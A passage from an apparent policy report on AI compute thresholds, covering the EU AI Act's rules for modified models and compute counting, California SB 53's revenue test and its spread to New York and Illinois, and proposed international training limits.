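The fallback is stricter in every row, by a factor of 3 to 30. A modifier therefore has good reason to make an estimate, and a developer that keeps its total secret may bring some of its customers under the law.

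### Who could reach the line

A company would become the provider of a modified version of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP on the modification. That much compute would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would also be enough to train a new model to the systemic-risk threshold.

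Very few companies could do that. The models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 came from a small group of developers, who had little reason to modify a competitor's model when they could train their own. A modifier would also need access to the weights, which most of these developers don't release, so the number of modifiers was probably close to zero. The Commission conceded that few modifications might meet its criterion at the time and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

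The one-third line proved easier to reach with a smaller, openly released model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a Cursor employee as saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. By that account, Cursor had added about three times the original's compute, or nine times the one-third that the criterion requires.

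Cursor says its own training accounts for 85% of the total compute behind the later Composer 2.5, which uses the same base. That is 5.7 times the compute used for the original model and 17 times the one-third threshold. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company trained Kimi further on a large dataset of code and then used reinforcement learning. Because the threshold is relative, these percentages show that Cursor is well past it without an estimate of Kimi's total compute, so the forward-looking rule had a clear case within eight months.

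### Why a third

The Commission gave reasons for having a threshold and for making it relative. For the value of one-third, it said only that it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly, to involve a lot of new data and, for the most advanced models, to alter the risks in ways the original developer couldn't foresee. A modification of one-quarter or one-half could also have these effects.

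In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) concluded that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They left the threshold to policymakers. To measure the change, they preferred to compare the two models' scores across broad areas of ability and add up the differences. Compute could serve as a cheaper substitute for this testing, but they wanted experiments to establish how well it predicts changes in behaviour, and the Commission's guidelines cite none.

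DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a third may be too high. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for the later training that improved its reasoning, or a quarter of the compute used before that stage. If another company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1, that company would have stayed below the one-third line, despite producing one of the most discussed models of 2025.

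Much smaller modifications can matter, as California's Assembly committee had pointed out about SB 1047. Hacker and Holweg proposed sorting modifications by kind rather than by compute. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they count minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would cover someone who strips out a model's safeguards with hardly any compute, who will always fall below the one-third line. It would also make many more people providers, and they would have to argue about what "minor" means. The Commission chose a line that is easy to apply and covers very few people, which is defensible for documentation duties but weaker for safety.

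### Did the published reasoning make the numbers better?

Lawmakers negotiated the 10^25 threshold behind closed doors, and the Commission justified it afterwards in a few sentences. In 2025, Erben and colleagues could still say only that lawmakers had "likely" meant it to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time. The 10^23 threshold, by contrast, came with a formula, a sample, a month of public consultation and worked examples.

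That openness led to at least one change. Between the draft and the final text, the Commission revised its sample and raised the figure tenfold. Outsiders can see the reason for the figure, dispute it and recalculate the result. They can also work out when the figure will need to change. Under the Commission's method, the nearest power of ten would become 10^24 only if a billion-parameter model were trained on more than about 53 trillion tokens.

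But the derivation shows only how much compute developers typically use for small models, not what those models can do, and the annex contains no test of generality. The link between size and generality comes entirely from the recital's figure of a billion parameters, for which the guidelines give no evidence. The calculation is careful, but it depends on a figure that lawmakers chose in much the same way as they chose 10^25.

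The one-third line went through the same consultation as the 10^23 figure and appears in the same document, but its value is no better supported than 10^25, and may be worse supported, because the Commission could at least name the models that 10^25 was meant to include. Publishing the reasoning made all these weaknesses easier to find. It improved the 10^23 figure mainly because data existed to correct it, but nobody had collected comparable data on modified models to correct the one-third line.

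## Powers of ten and the error in counting training compute

The main compute thresholds are all powers of ten: 10^20 operations per second for clusters, and 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations for models. The exceptions, such as California's 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models and the EU's fallback of a third of 10^25 for modified ones, look like fractions of those numbers. No legislator or official seems to have publicly explained the choice of such round numbers, so any explanation is an inference.

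Rounding a threshold to a power of ten makes clear that it is a rough proxy. Writing 10^25 suggests that the right value is between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, and nobody in 2023 knew it more precisely than that. A threshold of 2.3 × 10^25 would have implied more precision than anyone had. Powers of ten are also easy to remember and to copy into another law.

A coarse scale is also harder to adjust in one company's favor. In late 2023, The Future Society estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If any value had been negotiable, a lobbyist could have asked for a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25, which sounds like a technical adjustment and would have exempted GPT-4. With only powers of ten available, the lobbyist would have had to ask for 10^26, which would visibly have exempted every company. This protection is limited, because even the choice between 10^24 and 10^25 helped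 some companies more than others.

Any threshold, round or not, can give nearly equal amounts of compute different legal treatment, which is the usual objection to thresholds. A model trained with 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk and one trained with 9.9 × 10^24 doesn't, although the first used only 2% more compute. On the 2020 scaling curve, that lowers loss by 0.1%. A power of two such as 2^83, which is 9.7 × 10^24, would have the same problem as a power of ten. The problem is worse for training compute because developers can't measure the total to within 2%.

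### Two methods, two totals

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used, how long they ran and their utilisation. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models with enough published detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work that had to guess some of the inputs found differences of up to a factor of two.

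The model-based formula leaves out some arithmetic, including work that grows with the length of each text. Meta used some very long texts to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, while a more detailed count that includes this work gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, which typically falls between 20% and 60%. An outsider who knows the chips and the hours but not the utilisation could be wrong by a factor of three. The developer knows the figure, but usually calculates it by dividing the arithmetic the model needed by the maximum the chips could have done. Putting that figure into the hardware formula largely reproduces the first method's answer, so agreement between the two methods isn't always independent confirmation.

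Developers can also miscount by using a chip's speed for the wrong number format. Using an H100's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run gives twice the true total. A run that switches formats needs a separate calculation for each phase. If a chip uses several formats at once, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest one, which can overstate the total. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the format affects the hardware-based estimate but not the actual count.

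Recomputation can also make the two totals differ. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight, without improving the model. The Commission excludes these repeated operations, but a count of everything the chips did would include them.

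Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which changes the result by about 1%. Averaging helps when the two methods err in opposite directions, but it doesn't correct for computation that both leave out.

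### What belongs in the total

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to an article by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, so it hardly mattered what else a developer counted. The article describes three problems that have grown since. First, some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. Second, developers also use compute on activities that the rules leave out. Third, tools, or more compute when a model answers, can make a deployed system more capable without further training. Only the second is a counting problem, and the other two would remain even if developers counted every operation.

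Under the Act's preamble, the cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models. Based on this, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold, apart from a list of exceptions. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly updates parameters. The same model can therefore have a higher official total for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 threshold.

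Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test with two questions. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters? Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state? If the answer to either is yes, it counts. Their framework and the Commission's rules agree on many items but not on all of them:

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues | How much it can matter |
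|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | left out | left out | 50% in Clark's cost estimate |
| Generating private synthetic data | counted | left out | about 25% for phi-4 |
| Generating public synthetic data | left out | left out | could be as large |
| Training a "teacher" model | left out | left out | over 30-fold for DistilBERT |
| Running the teacher | probably counted | counted | over 4-fold if it is ten times larger |
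| Reinforcement learning | counted | counted | about 20% for DeepSeek R1-Zero |
| Building one mixture-of-experts model from ten equal models | all ten counted | one counted | 10-fold |
| Inactive parameters | left out | left out | 18-fold for DeepSeek V3 |

The compute used in failed experiments is the easiest to exclude from the count. Those experiments help a developer's staff learn what works, but so does reading other people's papers, and nobody proposes to count the compute used for those papers.

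The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to count. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because a developer can reuse the data for other models, much like text written by people. They also point out that it is hard to trace, since one well-known dataset used the output of 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. The phi-4 figure comes from Epoch AI, which considers that model an extreme case. Microsoft used GPT-4o to produce phi-4's synthetic data, and a company that buys text from another company's model usually can't know how many operations were needed to generate it.

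The Commission also requires developers to count samples that they generate and then reject, which can add more compute than the samples they keep. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate. Suppose a model of the same size produced a tenth of the training data this way. Generation would add a third to the training total, but only 3% if the developer counted just the samples it kept.

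In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting the teacher's training would increase the student's total more than 30-fold, and the same compute would be counted again for every other student of that teacher. The Commission leaves it out, so a company can train one enormous model and then release several strong ones that each have a low compute count. This rule is easier to administer, and the teacher would itself be covered if the company released it in the EU, but it makes compute a weaker proxy for the student's capabilities.

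Running the teacher takes additional compute. If it has ten times as many parameters as the student, each forward pass takes 20 operations per student parameter, compared with six for training the student. The Commission's list of exceptions mentions only the teacher's training, so its general rule probably covers these passes.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts under both approaches, but a developer can easily miss most of it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues include the games in the count because the games' value depended on the state of the model playing them. Language models that learn from their own attempts at problems raise the same issue.

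Even a complete count of training compute gives an operation of reinforcement learning the same weight as any other. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, on which it was probably based. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it produced longer reasoning before answering. Epoch AI judged that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A regulator could give reinforcement learning operations extra weight, but nobody knows how much.

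Some training steps use too little compute to affect the total much. Erben and colleagues examined one step in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model, which used pairs of better and worse answers. That step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. The compute this takes is harder to judge because developers rarely publish it.

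The last two rows of the table involve no subtle measurement. If a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the EU's threshold. Their reason is that the combination may mostly reuse abilities the models already have, though they concede that a company could exploit this to hide compute. If a developer instead merges several models' weights into a single set, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute unique to each model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Someone who put the larger figure into the usual formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that V3 was far above the EU's threshold.

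### A run just below the line

The Commission accepts any estimate that a developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, so the model may already be above the 10^25 threshold. In the annex on counting, the Commission asks the developer to document its uncertainty but gives no rule for an estimate whose margin crosses the threshold.

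With a 30% error, any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 14.3 × 10^24 could belong to a model on either side of the 10^25 threshold. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26, about 13% of them would fall in that range. A cautious regulator could require notification for estimates of 7.7 × 10^24 or more. This would catch every model above the threshold whose compute had been underestimated through an honest 30% error, but it would also produce a few unnecessary notifications.

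Suppose a developer knows that its direct training compute was exactly 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating synthetic data took another 25%, the same proportion as for phi-4, which brings the total to 10.6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rules, the model is above the threshold if the synthetic data is private and below it if the data is publicly accessible, even though the weights are identical. The Commission makes this distinction for a practical reason: developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. But the developer could escape the presumption by publishing its dataset, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

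Erben and colleagues would deliberately allow a similar error. Their framework doesn't require a developer to track minor activities in detail if together they use less than 20% of total compute. They argue that thresholds work on a scale of orders of magnitude, so even mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 for one of 4 × 10^25 changes little. That is true of their example because both figures are above the EU's threshold. But a developer that left 20% out of a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 would report 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

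### How fast better algorithms move the line

A counting error affects a model once, but better algorithms and data change how capable a model trained at any given threshold is, year after year. This change is much harder to measure than the compute of a single training run.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, at a rate k, and that better methods add a bonus. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, the bonus grew by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

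The sixfold figure is a central estimate in a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from four models per generation. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year. The standard earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found about threefold, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI's own estimate, for models from 2023 to 2025, is 16- to 60-fold. It includes improvements after pretraining and measures how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with an existing level of capability, which is the rate that matters to a regulator worried about models just below a threshold. Epoch AI's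 *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and estimates tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | Time for a tenfold drift | Time for drift to equal a 30% counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 40 months | 4.5 months |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 25 months | 2.9 months |
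| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 1.8 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 12 months | 1.4 months |
| 16-fold | low end, MIRI | 10 months | 1.1 months |

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at the same rate at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods and found that most individual improvements helped only a little. The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and it grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that, in their data, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, the capability achievable at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold will rise faster than at its 10^23 threshold. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so applying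 the pattern to the higher threshold means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude.

Drift also overlaps with the question of which compute to count. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data, including synthetic data and distillation, may explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms. If so, some of the apparent efficiency gain is compute that developers spent on other models and that the rules left out. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a sixfold gain.

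Drift in the compute needed for a given capability matters far more than ordinary counting error. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed has fallen 27-fold since December 2023, and if it grows sixfold each year, the compute needed has fallen 216-fold. At the sixfold rate, a capability that then took 10^25 FLOP would now take less than 5 × 10^22, which is below the EU's threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. That is hard to believe of every capability, which is a good reason not to treat the sixfold rate as constant. But even the threefold rate produces a change far larger than a 30% counting error. Counting error affects the status of only a few models near a threshold, whereas drift can mean that the threshold no longer separates the models it was chosen to separate. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International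 AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

The rules for what counts as training compute can matter as much as drift. The 18-fold difference for DeepSeek V3 equals about 19 months of progress at the rate of sixfold a year, and leaving out a teacher model's training can make a larger difference. A regulator should therefore settle what belongs in the total before trying to reduce a 30% error.

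### Whether 3 × 10^25 would have been better

Measurement error is a rough guide to how many digits a threshold should have. If regulators can choose only powers of ten, the nearest one may be as much as 3.2 times too high or too low for their purpose. If they can also choose values such as 3 × 10^25, the largest rounding error falls to a factor of about 1.8. That is still more than the typical factor of 1.4 between the two counting methods, so 3 × 10^25 would not be falsely precise. A threshold of 2.7 × 10^25 would be, because a permitted error of 30% is larger than the difference between 2.7 and 3.

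Finer steps would also make revision easier. Erben and colleagues want the EU to review its threshold twice a year. They calculate that each review should allow for a doubling, since the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. A threshold restricted to powers of ten can't be doubled. Their own recommendation, raising the threshold to 10^26, covers 17 to 20 months of growth in one step. A regulator limited to such large steps will tend to delay them, since each one changes the status of many models at once.

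However, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have been a mistake in December 2023, because it would probably have left out GPT-4. It would also have looked like a favour to OpenAI, and a round number helps to avoid that kind of suspicion.

An extra digit makes a threshold slightly better than a plain power of ten in a law that is regularly revised. It helps very little in a law that is never revised, because better algorithms offset a threefold difference in compute in twelve months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in about seven months if it improves sixfold.

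## The $500 million revenue test and the reuse of 10^26 in later laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, classifies AI developers by training compute and revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Revenue is easier to measure than training compute, which is hard to count, because every company already calculates its revenue each year.

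Large frontier developers have most of the duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on the risks of models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents.

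### Models or companies

The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They compared thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. They advised against general measures of company size, such as headcount, the example given in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). They reasoned that a small company can build a risky model, as they thought DeepSeek had shown, and that a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They considered training compute possibly the most attractive measure of cost, at least as a first filter. The Institute for Law & AI had also preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, in its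 comments on their draft.

Three weeks later, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argued instead that laws should cover large AI developers, whatever the properties of their models. Leading companies change more slowly than leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some dangers also don't belong to any one model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, or a company could combine two models that are harmless separately.

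Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They called the wording "simply illustrative" and gave no reason for the amount. They conceded that a spending test would miss smaller developers' models if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they had no good answer.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the California experts objected to "customary" measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works, and spending on AI research isn't one of those. SB 53 does use such a measure, gross revenue, but combining it with the 10^26 threshold keeps the law from covering a supermarket chain that is only trying out AI.

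SB 53 was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea in July 2025 than when it passed. The July version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), covered all of a developer's general-purpose models once the developer had trained one above 10^26 operations, and required it to explain why it left any of them out of its safety protocol. The September amendments excluded models below that threshold. A large company can therefore release a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a risk assessment of it, even if the company has trained another model above the threshold.

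### From $100 million to $500 million

The revenue test began as a suggestion from Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate. On 7 July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed limiting disclosure rules to the largest developers. It gave two example cutoffs that Anthropic had discussed internally: revenue "on the order of $100 million", or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It invited start-ups to comment on the amounts.

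Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection announced an amendment adding a $100 million revenue test, and cited Anthropic for the figure. The stated purpose was to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The amendment left out Anthropic's alternative test based on spending.

By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee listed the increase, a lower maximum fine and the removal of outside audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. That explains the increase, but nobody seems to have published a reason for choosing $500 million rather than $250 million or $1 billion.

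The revenue test serves the same political purpose as the $100 million training-cost test in SB 1047, which is to reassure start-ups, but serves it better. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has some duties, however little its chips cost.

### Who was above the line

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had revenue hundreds of times the $500 million threshold when the law passed. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $3.7 billion in 2024, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025.

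xAI shows why affiliates matter. Its AI business reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025, which would have put it right at the line. But it had merged with the social network X that March, and X's revenue was several times higher. The law's text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, including through intermediaries. Splitting a business into subsidiaries therefore doesn't help a developer stay below $500 million. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control.

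Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two start-ups that had each raised at least $2 billion, had little or no revenue and so fell below the $500 million test. Neither was known to have trained a model above 10^26, so the tier for smaller frontier developers may have been empty when the law passed. Raising the test from $100 million to $500 million probably didn't move any known company from one side of it to the other, which may have made the change an easy concession.

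Three trade groups argued that whether SB 53 applies should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. In a letter quoted by the committee, they cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. But DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations to train, so the compute test would have excluded it even without a revenue test. The example better supports lowering the compute threshold or adding a capability test than removing the revenue test.

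### A rich laboratory without customers

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing, roughly Safe Superintelligence's position in 2025, could train a model with seven times the threshold of 10^26 operations and still not be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is below $500 million. The training would cost about $1 billion, assuming H100s at $2 an hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

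The developer would then have to publish the basic facts about its model only if it released the model. Safe Superintelligence has said it doesn't plan to sell products on the way to superintelligence, so a company like it might go years without publishing anything. The most relevant duty for such a company, reporting on the risks of internal use, applies only to large frontier developers.

A spending test narrows this gap but might not close it. If the laboratory spent its $3 billion over two years, it would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year, but over four years it would not. Anthropic (2026) returned to the idea in a proposed federal law covering developers with either $500 million of revenue from AI or $1 billion of yearly spending on AI research. Counting only AI revenue also addresses the California experts' complaint about large companies in other industries.

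The revenue test also takes effect late for fast-growing companies. If a company launched its first product in February 2026 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft avoids most of this delay by including planned spending.

Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, now that a competitive model costs billions of dollars to develop. Both points support using the test to spare small firms. But the laboratory in the example isn't small in any sense relevant to safety, and it could easily afford to write a risk report.

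### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 had a revenue test. The RAISE Act measured companies by what they had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced New York's compute-cost and distillation provisions with California's language. Illinois enacted SB 315 later that year.

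| Law | Models covered | Which developers have the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | those that have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models |
| New York, as signed in December 2025 | same, with amendments agreed | same, with amendments agreed |
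| California, September 2025 | over 10^26 operations | those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York, as amended in March 2026 | over 10^26 operations | those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Illinois, 2026 | over 10^26 operations | those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds the same $500 million definition in all three current laws. Only New York exempts universities doing academic research.

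The original RAISE Act would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. A single training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is enough to make the laboratory a large developer under that version. New York lost this coverage when it adopted California's revenue test.

It also lost a way to cover distilled models, which can be far more capable than their own training compute would indicate. Judging by the timing and the amounts, the $5 million figure looks like a response to DeepSeek, which had reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. The clause would have been hard to enforce, since a developer could deny having copied a competitor's model, but it was the only part of any of these definitions aimed at capable models trained with little compute.

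### Deaths and dollars

These laws also need to define a catastrophe, because developers have to assess and manage the risk of one. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" and $500 million in damage. The RAISE Act as passed and the July version of SB 53 both used about 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The committee's only explanation was that such a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", which doesn't explain the choice of those particular numbers.

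The final SB 53 lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and kept the $1 billion damage threshold. The committee did not explain the change, which broadened the definition while most other amendments narrowed the bill. New York's amended law uses California's figures.

Other wording probably matters more than the difference between 50 and 100. The July definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law requires a single incident. Ten linked cyberattacks causing $150 million of damage each would have met the July definition, but a developer could argue that the final law treats them as ten separate incidents, each below $1 billion. The final law also excludes falls in share prices, so a company's stock market losses after an attack don't count towards the $1 billion.

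The exact death threshold hardly affects an assessment of biological weapons, since an attack that could kill 50 people could often kill 100. It matters more for an AI system that commits crimes or causes accidents without human oversight, where the harm could be smaller and easier to estimate.

### Where else 10^26 went

The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 pointed out that 10^26 was ten times the EU's threshold and matched SB 1047. It gave no other reason for the value. Governments and legislators have also used the number for several other purposes:

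- Export controls. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.
- Federal bills. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues used 10^26 in an April 2024 plan for federal oversight. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used it again in September 2025, in a bill that would ban developers from deploying a model unless they took part in a federal testing programme.
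- South Korea. The decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations if they also use the most advanced techniques and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights.

The export rule came closest to having its own reason for using 10^26. It exempted openly released models and closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling the export of a model makes little sense if a foreign buyer can download an equally good one. The largest well-known open model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained with less than 4 × 10^25 operations. A threshold somewhat above that fits the exemption, but 5 × 10^25 would also have fit.

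The two federal proposals did not explain the value. South Korea's government wanted to keep regulation to a minimum, which is probably why it chose the American figure over the European one, but it does not seem to have published its own derivation.

The executive order's reason for choosing 10^26 no longer applied when SB 53 reused the number. In October 2023, officials wanted a threshold above every existing model, and 10^26 was about five times the middle estimate of GPT-4's training compute. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would have reached about 3 × 10^26 by September 2025, and outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4 above that. A threshold with the same headroom would have been about 1.5 × 10^27. SB 53 was meant to cover the leading companies of the day, so a threshold below the largest runs suited its purpose, but it needed a different justification from the executive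 order's.

### What a shared number is worth

There is still a good case for copying. Companies can do one calculation for several laws, and a state that adopts its neighbour's definition can focus its limited expertise on the duties the law imposes. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. Doing so will be simpler if the federal rules cover the same companies as the state laws. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

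States with the same compute threshold can still cover different models unless they also share rules for counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with similar thresholds could count synthetic data or failed runs differently, so one state could cover a model that another exempts.

Repetition also makes a number look better supported than it is. Three state laws, two federal proposals and a Korean decree use 10^26, but most of them rely on the executive order for it, directly or through SB 1047, and the order contains no explanation for the number. A legislator who sees it in so many places could reasonably assume that somebody has tested it.

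A shared number is also harder to change. The July version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law. If California changes its threshold, New York and Illinois will have to amend their own laws or give up the common definition.

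## Compute limits in proposed international agreements

A Californian company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish documents and report incidents, but it may continue training. Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid training above a stated amount of compute. A ban needs a much stronger justification than a reporting requirement. Ben Horowitz's complaint that a model of the regulated size might be the one that cures cancer mostly didn't apply to the US executive order, but it fully applies to a ban. The drafters are more afraid of setting the limit too high, because someone could then train a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every intellectual task, and nobody might be able to control it.

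### Four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. Among the rest, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote an example treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed limits on both training and running AI. Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, wanted to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a worldwide "pause button" for training. Koopmanschap and Barten list these thresholds:

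| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

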